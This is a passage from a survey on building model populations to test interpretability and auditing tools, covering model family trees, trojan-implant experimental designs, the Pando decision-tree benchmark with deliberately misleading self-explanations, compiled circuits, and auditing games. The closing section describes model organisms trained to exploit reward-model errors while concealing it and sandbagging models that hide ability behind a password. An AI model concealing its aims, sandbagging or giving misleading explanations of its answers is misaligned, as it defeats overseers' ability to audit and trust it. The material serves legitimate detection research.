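*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) points out that a LoRA model of rank r differs from its base by a matrix of rank at most r in each layer. Two rank-8 models with the same base therefore differ from each other by a matrix of rank at most 16 in each layer. The models in *Pando* are also LoRA adapters.

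Frozen early layers provide a built-in control. Given the same input, they produce the same activations in every model, so those activations contain no information about an implant in the later layers. A tool that uses only the frozen layers should detect the implant no better than chance. If it does better, it is responding to something else, such as a difference between the prompts for implanted and clean models.

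After resetting some layers, the builder can freeze the remaining layers or train them along with the reset ones. If the remaining layers are frozen, the reset layers have to adapt to them. If all the layers train, the remaining ones can also change, and the experiment measures how much of their original structure remains.

### Why meta-models do better within a tree

In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) tested how much a common ancestor helps a meta-model. They trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier learned to distinguish 25 classes drawn at random from a pool of 50, and a linear meta-model predicted those classes from the classifier's weights. In one population, all the networks started from the same model, which had been trained for one epoch on images from 25 other classes. In the other, each network started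 from its own random initialization. The meta-model reached 84.4% accuracy on the first population and 50.2% on the second, where chance was 50%.

One pass through the data is very little training, so the benefit may come more from the common starting point than from anything the ancestor learned. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because no population shared a random start without the extra pass. In *Model Zoos*, results on raw weights were better with fixed seeds, which suggests that a shared random start can be enough.

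Adding training models from the same tree improved the meta-model, but adding models from other trees made it worse. With 350 training models from one tree, it was 84.4% accurate on that tree. Adding models from a second tree lowered this to 75.2%. Accuracy was 68.6% with three trees and 72.4% with four, even though the training set had quadrupled by then.

This matters more because public models seem to have few unrelated ancestors. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face. Twenty family trees contained half of them, and the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained over 70%. The study could count only models whose pages named a base model, and the site had about 800,000 models at the time, so the share among all public models is unknown.

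For a larger test they built *Model Jungle*, a population of 14,000 fine-tuned models. Its 4,000 image classifiers come from four pretrained networks, with 1,000 from each. One is a ResNet-101. The other three (DINO, MAE and a supervised model) are vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. Each classifier learned 50 classes chosen at random from 100, with a randomly chosen learning rate, number of epochs and other settings. They drew the classes and settings independently, so the two are not systematically related.

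The meta-model, ProbeX, takes the weight matrix of one layer and multiplies it by 128 learned vectors, called probes. It compresses each result, applies a relu, combines the results into a short description of the model, and predicts from this whether each of the 100 classes was in the training data. Guessing would again be right half the time:

| Tree | Layer statistics | Linear classifier on one layer | ProbeX |
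|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Supervised transformer | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |
| MAE | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| DINO | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |

Here the layer statistics are nearly useless for the three transformers, probably because each class makes up only 2% of a model's training data and hardly affects the overall distribution of weights. Unterthiner and colleagues used the same kind of statistics to predict accuracy almost perfectly.

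The other 10,000 models are LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each trained on five to ten pictures of one kind of object. ProbeX was trained to match their weights to text descriptions. On one half of this collection, it picked the right class out of 170 for 97.3% of new models. When choosing among 30 classes absent from its training set, it was right 89.8% of the time. The other half had 1,000 classes with only five models each, and accuracy on classes seen in training fell to 29.6%.

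Within a tree, ProbeX can recognise properties that were absent from its training data. It does not work on new trees, so Horwitz and colleagues train a separate ProbeX for each tree.

### Reading the offset from the base model

Simple algebra explains much of this pattern. A fine-tuned weight matrix is the base model's matrix plus an offset:

W = W_base + Δ

Within one tree, W_base is constant, so everything that distinguishes the members is in Δ. A linear tool, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results, gives

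score = v·W_base + v·Δ

where v stands for the coefficients. Suppose that the first term is 3.0 for models from base A and 5.0 for models from base B, and that an implant adds 0.4. A threshold of 3.2 separates implanted from clean models perfectly in A's tree. In B's tree, clean models score 5.0 and implanted ones 5.4, so the tool flags them all.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, tested what happens when the experimenter subtracts W_base first. They used a more elaborate successor to ProbeX on the *Model Jungle* classifiers and changed only the matrix that they subtracted:

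| Subtracted matrix | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Random matrix of equal norm | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| Pretrained weights | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| Average of the tree's training models | 95.4% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Matrix learned with the tool | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Subtracting the pretrained weights helped in three trees and made no difference for DINO. Subtracting the average weights of the base model's descendants worked almost as well, so an experimenter who has enough descendants doesn't need the base model. But accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when the researchers replaced 5% of each tree's training models with similar models from other trees, so the training models need to come from the right tree.

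Subtracting the pretrained weights also made it easier to share one meta-model across trees. Using mostly shared components instead of a separate meta-model for each tree lowered average accuracy by 2.84 points with raw weights and by 1.67 points after subtraction. All four trees were in the training set, so this does not show that the meta-model would work on a fifth tree.

Whether relying on offsets is a flaw depends on the tool's purpose. An auditor who has the base model can subtract it, as model diffing does, but an auditor who receives a single model of unknown origin has no base model to subtract. The offset also doesn't help if the base model already has the property, because the property is then in W_base.

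### A zoo with ten pretrained ancestors

A population with several ancestors lets researchers compare variation within and between families. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) built one with 250 models. They pretrained ten on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Seven learned from the labels, and three used contrastive learning, which trains a model to match altered versions of the same picture without labels. They then fine-tuned each of the ten in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They used every combination of three learning rates, two optimisers, two types of output head and two seeds for the head's starting weights, which gave 240 fine-tuned models.

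They measured diversity in behaviour and weights. The behavioural measures were accuracy, the generalisation gap and the share of pictures on which two models gave the same answer. Among models with at least 65% accuracy, that share averaged 76.5%. For the weights, they calculated the overall size, the distance between models, and the skewness and kurtosis of the distribution. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis is high when a few weights are extreme.

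The families were clearly separate. Fine-tuned models were on average 325 from their ancestor, while the ancestors were 2,753 from each other. The distance a model moved depended heavily on the optimiser. AdamW moved models by 448 on average, about 23% of the size of their weights, while SGD moved them by only 3.2, or 0.2%. A tool that measures distance from the base model could therefore detect which optimiser was used but fail to detect the implant.

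Kurtosis averaged 0.82 in the fine-tuned descendants of the supervised models and 2.99 in those of the contrastive models, with little spread in either group. If all the implanted models in a population had supervised ancestors and all the clean ones had contrastive ancestors, kurtosis alone would separate them.

The zoo also shows that filtering by performance can unbalance a crossed design. Falk and colleagues report that kurtosis differs between optimisers too, at 0.83 for SGD and 1.46 for AdamW. But the 65% cut-off removed every SGD model with a contrastive ancestor, since the best of them reached only 60.7%. The remaining SGD models all have supervised ancestors, and their kurtosis is almost exactly the supervised average, so the apparent effect of the optimiser is probably due to the ancestor. Researchers who filter a population this way need to check again that its factors are still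 crossed.

Comparing the seven supervised models doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining seed either, because they have only six different seeds and two of them used a batch size of 256 instead of 512. Five of the seven differ only in seed, and their ImageNet accuracies range from 69.0% to 71.4%.

### Retraining part of a network

Interpretability has few controlled studies of partial retraining. Computer vision researchers used the technique earlier, mostly for other questions. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) returned one layer at a time to its initial weights and tested the network without retraining. This measures how much the trained network depends on a layer, but not whether training would produce the same layer again. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) kept pretrained weights in the first n blocks of a network, re-initialised the rest and varied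 n, an early use of depth as an experimental factor.

In an early example from interpretability, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) froze the lower layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and trained one set of new top layers on the original activations and another on a random rotation of them. The rotation mixes the units together, which makes them harder to interpret individually. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. Since the frozen layers and the task were the same, the comparison shows that accuracy is a poor indicator of how interpretable a network's units are.

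The clearest study of inheritance in language models is by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained models with 127 million weights on different kinds of sequences. They then replaced the tokenizer, the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and the output head, and trained the whole model on English text. The layers in between, the *body*, kept their weights at the start but could change. The researchers repeated this second stage with three seeds for each body and checked which of the 144 attention heads had become induction heads:

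| Body at the start of the second stage | Overlap of induction heads between seeds |
|---|---|
| Random weights, the same for all three seeds | 0.00 |
| Trained on sequences of brackets | 0.03 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | 0.87 |
| Trained on English | 0.83 |

Overlap is again the number of heads two models share divided by the number found in either model. With a random or bracket-trained body, the induction heads formed in different places each time. The other two kinds of body already contained induction heads, and the new models reused them. So a researcher who finds the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of one model may be seeing the same inherited heads three times.

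Fittschen and colleagues also tested whether this circuit caused the inherited models' early advantage in predicting text. They copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from an English-trained model into a random one. After training on 30 million words, the recipient had 79% of the full advantage. Copying six random heads with the first layer gave 37%. Re-randomising the circuit in the English-trained model left 6%. The results come from one architecture, with three seeds per condition. The whole project took about 250 GPU hours, so a lack of compute isn't the main reason such studies are scarce.

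In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 weights to track nested brackets, then trained four more with their input and output weights frozen at the first model's values. The models behaved almost identically, but a sparse autoencoder trained on one model's internal activations reconstructed the others' worse than a constant guess would. Freezing the input and output weights had not made the models' interiors use the same directions for the same information.

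Rotating one model's activations to match another's brought the reconstruction almost back to normal. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. The reconstruction scores are weak evidence for this, because random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94–0.98, close to the rotated activations' 0.98–0.99. A better test is whether individual features respond to the same inputs in both models. On that test, rotation raised the correlation between models from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, so it explains part of the difference but leaves much of it unexplained. This is a single-author study of a very small model, although he found a similar pattern across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model he tested, and those seeds shared no weights.

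It is unclear how far up the network inheritance usually extends. In *Transfusion* (2019), the lowest layers of image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different seeds were much more similar than those of networks with different random starts, but the higher layers were hardly more alike. The inherited induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' models were higher up, in the fifth to ninth of 12 layers. Early layers tend to change less in any training run, as *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) confirmed, so a small change there is hard to interpret without a comparison run.

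### Relatives are not independent

Sharing weights largely removes permutation differences between models and lets many models use the same pretraining run. In the vision transformer zoo, averaging the weights of siblings that differed only in their fine-tuning seed sometimes improved accuracy. Averaging models from all ten ancestors never gave more than 1% accuracy, which is chance level, even after an alignment procedure. Each supervised ancestor took about four days to pretrain and each contrastive one about eight, so pretraining all 250 models separately would have taken years of computing time.

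Models that share a backbone provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Yang and Park (2026) measured this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

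They then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. For most of the seven, the fine-tuning seed changed the result much less than the pretraining seed did. Only models near the boundary between success and failure varied widely across fine-tuning seeds. For this ability, the effective sample size of the 98 fine-tuned models is therefore closer to seven.

Black-box tools can also detect that models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructed known families of language models from the tokens the models generate. If the implanted and clean models in a population have different ancestors, ancestry is therefore a confounder for black-box tools too.

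The safest split keeps whole families together and reserves some ancestors for testing. This requires knowing which models are related, but not exactly how. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 transformers from three trees, and a standard clustering method used weight distance to assign every model to the correct tree. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reliably distinguished related from unrelated pairs among 21 models from six families, all with the Llama-7B architecture.

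Finding each model's exact parent is harder. Falk and colleagues tested on their zoo a method based on weight distance and kurtosis. Its F1 score (1 is a perfect reconstruction) was 0.82 when the descendants were successive checkpoints of one run, but only 0.09 when they were siblings with different seeds. The method still classified 98.7% of possible links correctly, but only because almost no pairs of models are parent and child.

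Even separate ancestors are not fully independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers train on similar web data, and sometimes on text from older models. Linguists have a comparable problem with languages that share an ancestor. In *Computational Typology* (2025), giving each language family its own baseline greatly improved a statistical model's fit, and including the family tree improved it further. Researchers working with networks can similarly estimate a separate baseline score for each ancestor before judging the effect of an implant.

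### Crossing frozen depth, seed and implant

A crossed population can show whether a tool depends on shared layers. For example, researchers could start with a 12-layer language model, freeze its first 0, 4 or 8 layers, and reset all the later layers using one of ten seeds. They would then retrain the later layers on ordinary text, with or without examples of a trojan. Training every combination gives 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 models. The 20 models with no frozen layers keep nothing from the base, so they are trained from scratch.

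The implanted and clean models with the same depth and seed form a pair. They start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps, with harmless text in place of the trojan examples for the clean model. For frozen depth k and seed s, the quantity of interest is

gap(k, s) = score of implanted model − score of clean model

Suppose the tool's scores produce these invented results:

| Frozen layers | Average gap | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error with ten seeds |
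|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.019 |

The tool clearly detects the trojan when eight layers are shared. When none are shared, the gap is smaller than its standard error, so there is no good evidence that the tool works in that case. A researcher who tested only the bottom row would have thought the tool reliable.

Freezing eight layers leaves only four in which to learn the trojan, so its expression rate may differ between depths. The models may also become worse at predicting text. Either effect could be another explanation for the results, so the builder should measure both and match the expression rates.

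The design also needs a comparison between reset and inherited layers. Researchers could train another 20 models with the first eight layers frozen, fine-tuning the last four from the base model's weights instead of resetting them. If the tool works on these models but fails on the reset models with the same eight layers frozen, it probably depends on how the weights differ from a known starting point.

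The training and test sets for a meta-model need to be split by seed, with both members of each pair in the same set. Seeds 1 to 7 would give 56 training models and seeds 8 to 10 would give 24 test models. All the models that keep frozen layers would still share one ancestor. Repeating those conditions with three base models would bring the total to 20 + 3 × 60 = 200 and allow a test on models from an ancestor absent from the training set. Fittschen and colleagues' runs on 100 million words took about 40 minutes each on one GPU, so at that scale the 200 models would take around 133 GPU hours. Models this small can learn a trojan, but not the more complex behaviours that require a capable assistant.

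## Models built to follow a known rule

A trojan gives experimenters one known fact about each model, which is whether the trojan is present. They know much more about a model that reliably follows a complete decision rule they chose. They know the right answer for every input and which parts of the input determine it, so they can check whether a tool finds those parts. In some populations, they also know the circuit that computes the answer because they built it into the network.

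### Pando's decision trees

Pando, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, has 720 models, all LoRA adapters on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each model answers one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as a leather or cloth interior, and five are whole numbers, such as the price.

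Each model's rule is a random decision tree with depth d between 1 and 4. To make a tree, the researchers draw d different fields and arrange them so that every path from top to bottom tests each field once. Branches can test the fields in different orders and with different thresholds. Numeric tests split the inputs near the median, so about half go each way.

The leaves, at the ends of the branches, also get random labels, except that between 40% and 60% of all inputs must get a "yes". Otherwise an auditor could score well by always guessing the more common answer. At depth 2, each leaf covers about a quarter of the inputs, so exactly two of the four leaves must be "yes".

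The design crosses scenario, depth and three kinds of explanation training, with 20 models in each of the 36 cells. Every model has its own tree, so differences between the explanation conditions include some chance variation in how hard the trees are. Within a condition, all tools are tested on the same models.

Each model trains on 100,000 examples. About 1,000 sentence templates present the fields in varied wording and order, and about 600 phrasings ask for the decision. The test uses a single format that never occurs in training, so a model can't pass by learning a rule that only works with familiar phrasing. The researchers also trained 480 models with the same format in training and testing, and the tools ranked in mostly the same order.

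A model enters the population only if it gets more than 95% of 2,000 new inputs right in the test format. Between 88% and 92% of models pass. The researchers retrain the others from scratch with a new seed.

### One tree and one input

Here is an invented depth-2 tree for the car scenario:

| Interior | Fuel economy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | Above 35 mpg | Yes |
| Leather | 35 mpg or below | No |
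| Cloth | Above 33 mpg | No |
| Cloth | 33 mpg or below | Yes |

For a new black BMW from 2020 with a leather interior, 30 mpg and a price of $50,000, the answer is "no" because the interior is leather and 30 is not above 35. The other eight fields don't affect the answer. Neither relevant field predicts the answer well alone, since about half of all leather cars and about half of all economical cars get a "yes".

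The training target for this car depends on the explanation condition:

- **No explanation:** "no"
- **Faithful:** "no, because interior = Leather and mpg ≤ 35"
- **Misleading:** "no, because color = Black and price > 45,000"

The misleading reason comes from a second tree of the same depth that uses none of the same fields. The answer still comes from the true tree, and the second tree would give a different answer about half the time. The same reason can therefore accompany "yes" for one car and "no" for another. A careful auditor could notice this, whereas misleading reasons that matched the answers more consistently would be harder to detect.

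### The elicitation confounder

If a model would state its rule when asked, an auditor who discovers the rule with a white-box tool hasn't shown that looking inside the model was necessary. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*, and they use the three explanation conditions to control for it.

Unequal access to the model can also distort a comparison between tools. In AuditBench, for example, the black-box auditor could ask the model many questions, while the sparse autoencoder results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts, according to *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a recap by one of the researchers. In Pando, every tool works on the same ten inputs.

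Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the inputs and answers that the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which in every case also sees X. Then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

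I stands for mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides 0.69 nats when both answers are equally likely. If W adds no information, the right-hand side is zero and the tool can't help.

The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer. Its accuracy is therefore one half plus the average distance between the probability of "yes" and one half. Learning W changes that probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average to the square root of half the information.

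For example, suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.6 before the auditor sees the tool's output. The output then moves it to 0.9 or 0.3, equally often. The auditor's best guess was right 60% of the time and is now right (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of the time. The output provides 0.205 nats of information, so the bound is √0.1025 = 0.32, and the gain of 20 percentage points is within it. If the output moved the probability only to 0.65 or 0.55, the best guess would always remain "yes" and the gain would be zero, even though the auditor had learned something.

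The bound is loose unless the information is close to zero. A 5-point gain needs at least 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats it takes to settle the question. At 0.69 nats, the bound is 59 points, more than the largest possible gain of 50.

It also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real auditor may overlook patterns in the answers it has seen, and a tool that adds no information can still help by pointing them out.

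### Results by type of explanation

For each model, an auditor sees the answers to ten random inputs out of 100, half of them "yes" and half "no". GPT-5.1 reads these ten answers, with or without the output of one tool, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The score is the share of its predictions that match the model's actual answers:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
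|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, with a search over trees instead of GPT | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

RelP (relevance patching) is a form of gradient attribution that changes how gradients pass through certain operations in the network. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model produces its answer. Each score is an average over about 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus two points.

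The models' explanations of their own answers were the most useful information when they were faithful. To get an explanation, the researchers started a reply with the model's answer and "because", then had the model generate the next ten tokens. Ten tokens are probably too few for a reason with three or four conditions, so longer explanations might have helped even more.

When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods added 2.6 to 4.7 points (summarised by Zhong and colleagues as 3 to 5) to the score from the ten answers alone. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition. No auditor in the table had both a tool's output and the model's explanation, so these gains do not directly measure the quantity in the bound.

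The method in the last row samples 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it scored about as well as RelP in the misleading condition and better than ordinary gradients. It does assume that the rule is a tree, which GPT-5.1 had to work out. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently did not use all the information in the ten answers, and part of the gain from gradients could come from making up for that.

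The evidence that gradients help to identify the right fields is stronger. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields named in each proposed rule with those in the planted tree, using an F1 score that penalises missing and extra fields. Without explanations, RelP reached 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree search and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with only the ten answers.

Knowing which fields a deep tree uses isn't enough to predict its answers. RelP improved accuracy over the ten answers alone by 6.5 points at depth 2 but by 3.6 points at depth 4, where it scored only 60.8%. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, so ten examples can't cover them all. For one depth-3 model that used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, an auditor identified colour and drivetrain but missed horsepower, and predicted the model's answers correctly 75% of the time.

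To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers analysed the scores that each tool gave to the five binary fields in the car scenario. Whether the model's rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while 47% depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens therefore gave much the same output whatever rule the model followed. The sparse autoencoder's features had a similar problem. For a model that said "yes" to used cars, some of the strongest features concerned BMWs and car models in general.

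An automated search produced only small further gains. Over about 25 hours, the coding agent Claude Code tried 78 versions of the auditor, including some that combined RelP with the model's explanations. The best version beat RelP by 2.0 points on the car models and by 0.8 points on models with misleading explanations.

In the recap, the researcher trusts Pando's negative results more than its positive ones. Each field corresponds to a few specific tokens, so gradients can locate it easily, which might not be true in a real audit. But the negative results are also limited, because Pando used autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools designed for the original Gemma model without adapting them to the fine-tuned ones. These tools may have no features for the new directions that LoRA can add.

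An auditor's result can also change between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on one depth-3 model, and it proposed a different rule each time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. On a depth-1 model, it found the right rule in all five runs.

### Effects of the accuracy filter

Removing the models that failed to learn their rules could make a tool look better than it is, since a tool may work best on models that learned cleanly. The effect on Pando's averages is probably small because about 90% of models pass. If RelP's gain of 4.7 points in the condition without explanations fell to zero among the rejected 10%, the average gain over all the models would still be about 4.2 points (0.9 × 4.7).

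The filter matters more for comparisons between depths, because depth-4 models fail more often and are therefore selected more strictly. Retraining on the same tree with a new seed keeps hard trees in the population, but it favours runs in which the model happened to learn the tree well. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with DPO, their default settings reached 95% for all 20 depth-1 trees but for only seven of the 20 depth-4 trees. Adjusting the settings until every model passes would therefore confound depth with the harshness of training.

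In Pando, depth is confounded with loss of chat quality. Wang and colleagues found that depth-1 models without explanations kept 89.6% of the original model's chat quality score, while depth-4 models kept 79.6%.

A model can pass the filter without having learned the whole tree. Each leaf of a depth-4 tree covers about 6% of inputs, so a model could be wrong on three quarters of one leaf's inputs and still pass. Such errors don't affect the main accuracy score, which uses the model's actual answers, but they could affect the field score, which uses the planted tree. Releasing the rejected models with their accuracies would let other researchers measure how a tool's performance depends on how well the model learned the rule.

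### Circuits known by construction

A model can follow its tree perfectly without representing a tree internally. A network that follows the invented car rule could check the interior first and then choose which fuel threshold to apply, or it could have four detectors, one for each row of the table, and add up their outputs. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models contain explicit trees. Pando can therefore test whether a tool finds the right fields, but not whether it correctly describes the computation. The release stores each planted tree in a file called "circuit.json", but the tree describes only the model's behaviour.

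Researchers can test tools that look for real circuits on models whose circuits they wrote themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) described a compiler that, without any training, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately and becomes a feed-forward layer, which also handles each position separately. The other selects positions and averages their values, and becomes an attention head.

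For example, one program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer does the marking and an attention head does the averaging. The network stores 14 numbers at each position, and the researcher knows exactly which 12 describe the input, which one holds the mark and which one holds the average.

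Compiling needs no training, so most of the effort goes into writing programs. *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write them. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) generated a large set of programs with their compiled weights and trained a meta-model to recover the program from the weights. The meta-model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs computed the same function as the original program.

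It is doubtful whether such a meta-model would work on ordinary networks. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every variable has its own place, while trained networks tend to spread many quantities over the same numbers. A tool could succeed on compiled networks because of their tidy layout.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to use known circuits. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

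Their method relies on *interchange interventions*, which copy activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a program adds a and b, stores the sum, and then adds c. For the input (1, 2, 3), it stores 3 and outputs 6. For (4, 5, 6), it stores 9. Replacing the stored 3 with 9 in the first run changes the output to 12. The researchers choose a component of the new network to hold the stored sum, copy its activations from the second run into the first, and train the network until it also outputs 12.

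An earlier version of the method stopped there, and components outside the intended circuit often still affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this. In the example, copying activations into any component outside the circuit must leave the output at 6. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of test succeeded every time on the validation data. The weight distributions of these networks resembled those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than the distributions of compiled weights do.

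On this benchmark, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove. Earlier tests on hand-found circuits had not separated the two methods. But the training method may have influenced this result. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and the small gradients may have hurt subnetwork probing and other gradient-based methods. ACDC may also have benefited because its interventions resemble those used in training.

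The circuits may also be incomplete. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuits with their averages did not change the output, but setting them to zero did. Zeroing can push a network into states that never occur naturally, so the test itself may have caused the change. Each network performs only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues considered their networks too simple for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders.

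### Different algorithms for the same task

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) varied the algorithm while keeping the behaviour nearly the same. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to make 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate, so a black-box tool could distinguish the algorithms only by the networks' rare mistakes.

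Their white-box measure, *congruity*, is high when two networks' activations are as similar to each other as to those of altered copies of the same network. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. However, all 100 networks for a program descend from one handwritten transformer, so high congruity could reflect shared ancestry rather than a shared algorithm. The similarity among different sorting programs suggests ancestry isn't the whole explanation, but using several independent transformers for each algorithm would be a better test.

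In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put known algorithms into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They fine-tuned it on three tasks: matching brackets, counting a letter and adding two numbers. They trained the model to give the right answers while encoding the variables of a compiled program in its activations. They could then read the variables from the activations, and adding noise to the variables harmed the answers much more than adding noise in random directions.

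Outside the training range, the results depended on the task. On bracket sequences three times as long as usual, the model was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for a model fine-tuned without the program. The counting model scored 99.2% on ordinary tests but only 2.8% on sequences three times as long, no better than its counterpart without the program. An experimenter who plants an algorithm this way may therefore know how the model works only on inputs like those in training. Each result comes from a single seed.

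Ordinary training may not produce a simple program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that its method often recovered short programs from trained transformers that worked on inputs longer than those seen in training, but failed on transformers that did not work on longer inputs. A tool that does well only on planted programs might therefore have nothing to find in those transformers.

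Sparse transformers are a different kind of testbed because researchers identify their circuits after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), manually interpreting each of three circuits took about a day. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for small groups of neurons that reproduced the model's prediction for a given prompt. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, with a median of 12 neurons. These circuits may be easier to understand than those in ordinary models, but they come from one circuit-finding method. Using them to score another method would measure how well the two methods agree, not whether either is right.

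Even a planted circuit may not be the only correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could fit its internal activity. A benchmark that accepts only the builder's circuit could therefore mark a valid alternative as wrong. One remedy is to score an explanation by how well it predicts the network's response to new interventions, whether or not it matches the original program.

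## Language models with hidden behaviours in a factorial design

Most behaviours that concern safety researchers have no exact description, unlike a decision tree. A model might quietly favour one country in its policy analysis, or praise users too much in ways that are hard to define. To study such behaviours, researchers train *model organisms*, models that show a chosen behaviour, and test tools on them. The experimenter knows the behaviour, and an auditor tries to identify it.

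### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a hidden property into a model and another team tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues introduced the format in 2025 with a single model, which they trained to exploit errors in reward models (the networks that score a language model's answers during training) and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the aim.

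A technique that works on one model organism may fail on a close copy. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Two black-box techniques had sometimes exposed the original model's aim: having it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) and having it continue a third-person account of an assistant's odd behaviour (11.4%). Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model.

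The drop from 11.4% is clearly real. The drop from 1.2% may not be, because the researchers took only 100 samples with each technique, and even at the original rate there is about a 30% chance that none of them would contain a disclosure. It is also impossible to tell from two models why the results differ, since the models differ in base model, training objective and concealment training.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used five models in each game. Some of the models were *sandbaggers*, which perform below their ability on tests, and others were innocent. The sandbaggers performed normally when the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could verify that they still had the ability. The team that trained the models also gave some of them harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

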